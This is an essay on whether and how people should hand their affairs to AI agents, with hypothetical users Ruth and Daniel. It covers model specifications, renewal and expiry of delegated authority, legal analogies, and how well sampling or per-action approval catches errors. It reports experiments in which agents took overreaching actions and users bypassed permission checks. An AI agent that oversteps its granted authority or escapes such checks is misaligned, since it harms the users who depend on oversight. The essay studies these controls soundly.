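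The lock would probably fail under the same rules. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a later instruction replaced a conflicting earlier one if both had the same level of authority. Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version, which also requires GPT to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. Ruth's request in October would therefore override her instruction in March. That is the right result for her, but the rule is rather blunt, since it would also have GPT untie Odysseus when he shouted and drop the fourteen-day wait as soon as Ruth told it to sell. GPT could at least ask her first whether this was the panic she had warned it about.

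It is less clear whether Ruth can waive reports. The Spec has a principle on controlling and communicating the side effects of GPT's actions. OpenAI used to class it as a "root" rule, which no user can override, but has now moved it to a level at which users can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although according to an AI model he consulted it made no practical difference. Ruth might now be able to waive reports of side effects, but the Spec also requires GPT to make its actions legible, and it is uncertain how far one user can waive that requirement.

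OpenAI also has a short list of red lines, which Mowshowitz says are unchanged. One is that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models "for undermining human autonomy". The same sentence mentions manipulation and "targeted or scaled exclusion", so the company seems to have been thinking of what people might do to others with AI, not what someone like Ruth chooses for herself.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own affairs, and people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Claude should also be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have, and cooperate with arrangements for overseeing power and taking it back. This gives Claude a fairly direct reason to decline Ruth's recovery codes. But the constitution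 doesn't settle how much authority over one private person's life is too much, and its warnings about power that nobody can take back are mainly about society.

Published rules describe what a company is aiming for, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A user who relies on GPT to hand back her accounts therefore has good reason to keep her own passwords as well.

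### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

A month after OpenAI revised its rules, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He expected them to want to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions.

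Rival executives had already spoken against the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

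Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering free will. He said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were efficient, and distinguished such rule from letting AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

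The dispute was mostly about society, and the arguments don't carry over easily to private life. When a country hands its government to an AI system, the people in favor also commit those who voted against it, and their children, whereas Ruth commits only herself. Someone could therefore agree with Wang about society and still think Ruth should do as she likes with her mail. Self-determination even counts in her favor, since it includes deciding how much of one's own life to manage.

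Total delegation also fits Amodei's distinction poorly, because Ruth's AI agent doesn't govern anyone else, but "look after my affairs" isn't a task it can finish. The dispute came closest to her case when Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Mills (2026) quotes the remark at greater length in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The complaint is a reasonable test for every company that sells AI agents, including Amodei's. A customer could check fairly easily whether an agent will accept an instruction to ignore her, keep no record or carry on forever.

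Private choices could still add up to a public problem. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Mill similarly worried that a free constitution could not last among people with no practice in managing common affairs, so he wanted ordinary people to serve on juries and run local institutions even where officials would do the work better. If millions of people stopped managing even their own affairs, that practice might become rarer still. But Mill treated this as a question of education, not liberty, and people learn much less about public life from handling a gas bill than from serving on a jury. Having an AI agent deal with her invoices might give Ruth time to sit on the town council.

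## Whether an AI agent should hand authority back at intervals

An end date is the mildest of the three conditions an AI agent could attach to Ruth's request, and Mill comes close to recommending one. Just after the slavery passage in *On Liberty*, he says that perhaps every contract, except those about money, should leave people some freedom to back out. He then reports the stronger view of Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman, that a contract for personal services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time.

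Humboldt argues for this in *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, written in the 1790s. He says nobody can plan perfectly for the future, so a moment's thoughtlessness can bind a person for years. How far the law should help depends on how much of the person the contract binds. A sale of goods should stay binding because it rarely creates a lasting relationship, trade needs certainty, and being held to their word is good for people's character. Marriage affects a person's whole existence, so either spouse should be free to leave at any time without giving reasons. For service contracts that narrowly restrict someone's liberty, the state should set a time limit based on how serious the restriction is and what the work requires. Until then, neither party may leave without the other's consent. After that, the contract lapses "unless renewed", even if both parties waived this protection at the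 start.

Mill's exception for money contracts probably doesn't cover Ruth, even though much of what she hands over is money. Humboldt would hold people to a sale because the goods now belong to someone else, who needs to know that he can keep them. When Ruth lets an AI agent manage her accounts, nobody acquires her savings, so her arrangement is a personal service.

California has a time limit much like Humboldt's. Employers there cannot enforce a contract for personal services against an employee for more than seven years. The actress Olivia de Havilland relied on this limit when she sued the film studio Warner Bros. in August 1943. Her contract had begun in May 1936, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw. It let the studio suspend her without pay when she refused a part and add the suspended time to the end of the contract. The court held that seven years meant seven calendar years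 and that she could not have waived the limit in advance. A time limit protects nobody if the party it restrains can extend it, so an AI agent whose authority ends in March should stop then, even if it has not finished a task.

### What a renewal adds

Mill's slave cannot leave, so his staying is no evidence that slavery suits him. If Ruth's AI agent loses its authority every March unless she renews it, she has to act for the delegation to continue. She also decides after a year of experience, and Mill trusted such judgments more than those made beforehand. Ten's renewable "slavery" contract and the monk's temporary vows work the same way.

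An expiry date does less for Ruth than for Humboldt's servant. The servant can't leave until his term ends, so the date frees him, but Ruth could leave the unreviewed arrangement at any time. A renewal date would give her an occasion to decide whether to continue, and give everyone else better evidence of what she wants. It would make her freer only in the locked arrangement, where a twelve-month limit would at least have let her out the following March.

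The strength of the evidence depends on what happens if she does nothing. The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied this in *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), using records from a payment card network. Most subscriptions renew automatically until the customer cancels. But when a bank replaces the customer's card, the subscription stops unless the customer enters the new details. Cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. The economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

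These customers had been free to cancel, just as Ruth is free to switch off her AI agent, yet many were apparently paying for things they no longer wanted. That an arrangement continues by default is therefore weak evidence that it suits the person. A lapse doesn't prove that someone no longer wanted a service, since some people may just not have bothered to find their card. Still, if Ruth has to act to keep her AI agent and does so, we learn more about whether it suits her than if it had continued by default for another year.

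### Four designs

A person may have every right to take her affairs back from an AI agent but be unable to do so in practice. She may no longer know what is going on or how to do the work. What the agent has learned about her may be hard to pass on, and its promises may bind her. Returning something to her at intervals could help with each of these problems.

| What returns to the user | What it mainly protects against | How Ruth might set it up |
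|---|---|---|
| The authority itself, which lapses unless she renews it | Only the AI agent knows how she likes things done | Every March, the agent writes a handover that another agent could use, and she renews, changes or ends the arrangement |
| Information, in regular plain-language reports | She no longer knows her own affairs | One page a month on what the agent spent, what it refused and what falls due |
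| Decisions of certain kinds | The agent makes promises that she has to keep | It asks about health, close relationships, sums over $500 and any work lasting more than a month |
| The work, in practice periods | She has forgotten how to do it | She runs her own money for one week a year |

OpenAI has already written a version of the first design into its rules. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) required every grant of independence to include a "shutdown timer", after which the model stops until the user confirms a new scope. Users could not waive this requirement. However, the Spec set no maximum length, so a ten-year timer would have satisfied it. OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec. A good renewal also needs the handover file. If the AI agent has written down what it has learned about Ruth, she can compare providers without having to teach a new agent from scratch.

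Meta promises Muse users a complete audit trail, but at 200 actions a week that would run to more than 10,000 entries a year, so a report has to be selective. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied understood their AI agents mainly through what they could see and review, and were much less sure what happened behind the scenes. Ruth's report should therefore give extra space to what the agent declined on her behalf, because she will notice a strange parcel on the doorstep but find no trace of an invitation the agent turned down. The spending totals should come from her bank, since an agent that is wrong about what it spent will repeat the mistake in its own summary.

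Price alone is a poor guide to which decisions an agent should hand back. In the OpenClaw experiment, Pochampally and colleagues found that students most wanted to be asked about the action they could not undo and another person would see. A refundable $2,000 flight may need less of Ruth's attention than a two-line email to her sister. For some kinds of action, she would do better to choose "never" than "ask". In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered, while "ask" rules only sent such actions back to the participants, who usually approved them. None of the participants' requests that day required the assistant to read private data, yet 23 of the 35 people who set rules chose "ask" for it and only 10 chose "never".

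A practice week works like a fire drill. Ruth pays her own bills and finds out that she has forgotten how to log in to the gas company's website, and whether the handover file makes sense to someone who didn't write it. The AI agent can stay in the background and warn her if she is about to miss a deadline. Nobody has tested whether one week a year is enough to maintain these skills. It probably is for household bills, which she paid for decades, but someone who has delegated everything since he was nineteen would need longer because he would be learning the work for the first time.

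### Guardians, trustees and proxies

Courts have more experience than software companies in handing one person's affairs to someone else. In Michigan, a court must review an adult's guardianship within a year and then at least every three years, and must appoint someone to investigate. The guardianship continues unless the court changes it. In France, a judge must set a term for the guardianship, normally no more than five years initially, and it expires unless the judge renews it.

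The French rule is better suited to AI agents, because the person gets her powers back if nobody pays attention. Review alone can achieve very little. California's courts supervised Britney Spears's conservatorship throughout, and it still lasted thirteen years. But guardianship is an imperfect model for Ruth, because an outsider reviews it on behalf of someone a court has found unable to decide. Ruth is competent, so she should review the delegation herself.

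The law on ordinary mandates follows a different pattern, with fixed time limits for people who delegate power over somebody else's interests and looser rules for people who delegate only their own affairs. A Michigan parent can delegate the care of a child by power of attorney for no more than 180 days, and an English trustee can delegate his powers by power of attorney for at most twelve months. By contrast, under the model statute that many American states follow, a shareholder's proxy expires after eleven months unless the shareholder writes in a longer period. A power of attorney over one's own property needs no end date.

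An AI agent may have reason to insist on an end date even though Ruth can give her nephew authority without one, because human arrangements tend to end by themselves. A nephew marries, moves to another city, gets tired of the job or asks Ruth awkward questions over lunch, and any of these may make her think again. An AI agent could run for thirty years without anything like that happening.

### Checking 200 actions a week

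Instead of having an AI agent hand authority back at intervals, a person could approve each of its actions in advance. As an invented example, suppose that Ruth's agent takes 200 actions a week and she spends 30 seconds approving each one. She would spend 100 minutes a week on approvals, or about 87 hours a year, which is more than two working weeks.

Suppose instead that she checks a random 5% of the AI agent's actions after the fact and spends two minutes on each. That is ten actions and 20 minutes a week, or about 17 hours a year. Each error has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample. If the agent makes ten errors in the year, the chance that she misses all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so she has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. With 50 errors, that chance rises to about 92%.

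| Share of actions checked | Hours a year | Chance of finding at least one of 10 errors | Chance of finding at least one of 50 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 17 | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 35 | 65% | 99% |
| 25% | 87 | 94% | Over 99.9% |

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that Ruth recognizes every error she looks at for two minutes. But people who approve every action miss errors too. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If Ruth caught errors at that last rate, approving all 200 actions a week would give her a 40% chance of catching at least one of ten errors, the same as checking the 5% sample, but would take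 five times as many hours.

Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and its testers were not working on their own projects. Yan's results are more favorable to approval. The people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, although they took only about eight seconds per request. But their simulated day was short, many of its actions were overreaching, and they had nothing to do except supervise. Ruth would be looking for a few errors among thousands of correct payments while working on a translation, so her results would probably be closer to those of Anthropic's testers.

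Approval has the clear advantage that it can stop an error before any harm occurs, whereas a sample can only reveal it afterwards. Sampling is good at finding mistakes that recur, such as a subscription the AI agent keeps renewing, but almost useless against a single disaster, which a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including. Ruth would therefore do best to decide the few large or irreversible matters herself and sample the rest. A separate program should draw the sample, because one chosen by the AI agent would be worthless as a check on it. When she finds something wrong, she needs a way to say whether she objects to that one action or to the whole approach, a distinction that Salerno and colleagues think permission systems should make.

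### Approval by reflex

Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which makes the approvals less safe. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes studies of older technology that support this. They found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people accept consent boxes out of habit when the boxes look like familiar boilerplate.

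The content of the requests makes this worse. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show a single line of raw computer code, so users get the least information about the decisions they face most often. Many users give up reviewing every request, and Anthropic reports that 62% of its coding agent's users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands to the computer.

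This is a good objection to asking often, but a weaker one to asking once a year, because people seem to pay more attention to rarer and larger questions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans far more often than single requests, and a renewal is more like a plan. Ruth might still accept the renewal unread, as people do with license agreements, particularly if it consists of four pages and a "Renew" button. It might work better to show her three things the AI agent did that year and ask which she would have done differently. She can't answer that by reflex, and it takes less time than reading four pages.

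Providers would learn very little about whether renewal works from a survey in which users say it makes them feel in control. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, although those who wrote their own rules let more overreaching actions through.

### When a lapse does harm

A lapse does the most harm when the person affected is unable to renew. In 2023, American states resumed checking who was still eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. More than 25 million people lost their coverage over the next year and a half. According to KFF, a health policy research group, about two-thirds of them lost it for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, rather than because a state had found them ineligible.

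Daniel would very likely be one of those people. If his AI agent stopped paying the rent because he had failed to answer a renewal notice, it would recreate the problem he hired it to solve. A lapse should therefore reduce the agent's authority without ending it. If Daniel doesn't answer, the agent keeps paying for his rent, heating, insurance and prescriptions, but stops buying other things, writing to people and taking on commitments. It also tells his sister, if he has named her as a contact for this. The remaining authority has no end date, but it covers only payments that almost anybody in his position would want someone to make, and he can cancel it at any time.

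Other people may also depend on the arrangement. Mill thought that Humboldt had decided the question on grounds that were too simple, because an engagement may have put third parties in a position they would not otherwise be in. If the authority Ruth gave her AI agent lapses in March and a translation is due in April, the agent should at least tell the publisher that Ruth will have to confirm the date herself. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model was similarly supposed to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before doing anything irreversible, for example by recording what it had done and how to reverse it.

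### Whether forced return is paternalistic

Humboldt anticipated the objection that his time limit was a legal privilege, which people should be free to decline like any other. He replied that the limit stopped nobody from serving for life and only prevented others from forcing a person to continue. This seems right for a servant who has changed his mind, but it doesn't justify forcing Ruth to renew her agent's authority, since nobody is making her continue. A law that made every AI agent's authority lapse for the user's own good would have to assume that she would live better if she paid more attention to her affairs, which may be true but is a judgment Mill leaves to her.

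The proxy rule is a better model. The AI agent's authority could last a year unless Ruth chooses a longer period, and choosing one should take a few seconds. She would give up very little, and people who otherwise never think about the question would have an occasion to do so.

There is still a case for an outer limit of perhaps five years that Ruth can't remove, to protect other people rather than Ruth herself. People die, lose their memory or forget that they ever opened an account. An AI agent that went on accepting translations after Ruth's death would harm the publishers who relied on it, and criminals could use an abandoned agent that still has working passwords. Mill's principle allows society to guard against such harm. Daniel's rent payments could continue past the limit if someone confirmed that he was alive and still living in the flat.

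Compulsory practice periods are much harder to defend. They would make a woman who feels well for only two hours a day spend that time on the phone with her pharmacy to preserve a skill she may never need. An AI agent can offer a practice week and explain its purpose, but it should accept a refusal.

### When Ruth doesn't read, or doesn't want to be asked

Suppose the renewal page arrives in March and Ruth taps "Renew" four seconds later. The AI agent should accept her decision. She is entitled to decide without reading, as people do when they renew a library card, and testing her comprehension would treat her as a ward. The agent can infer that she wants the arrangement to continue, but not that she approves of everything on the page. If paragraph nine gave the agent a new power to borrow money, it shouldn't treat that power as granted. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating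 repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people also approve when they are tired or in a hurry.

The AI agent could then try once more in a different form, perhaps a single sentence such as "I have turned down your cousin four times this year". She is more likely to take that in than a longer report. If she ignores it too, the agent should not raise the matter again until the next renewal. The agent should report anything urgent, such as a missed hospital appointment, without waiting for the renewal page.

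One evening, after the eleventh question of the week, Ruth writes, "Never ask me again." She most likely means the questions about small payments, and the AI agent should stop asking those at once. If she means all questions, it can still do much of what she asks. It can decide on large purchases within a budget, leave reports for her to open if she wants instead of sending them, and move the renewal date out to the five-year limit. But there are a few things it can't settle by guessing. It still shouldn't write to Irene as though Ruth had been thinking of her, so it must either leave such letters unwritten or tell Ruth the news and let her decide whether to reply.

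Her request resembles the March instruction, because in both cases she makes one decision that covers all the years ahead. But she can reverse this one by sending another message, so the AI agent has no good reason to resist it. The agent should tell her how to reverse the decision and when the authority will expire, and then stop asking.
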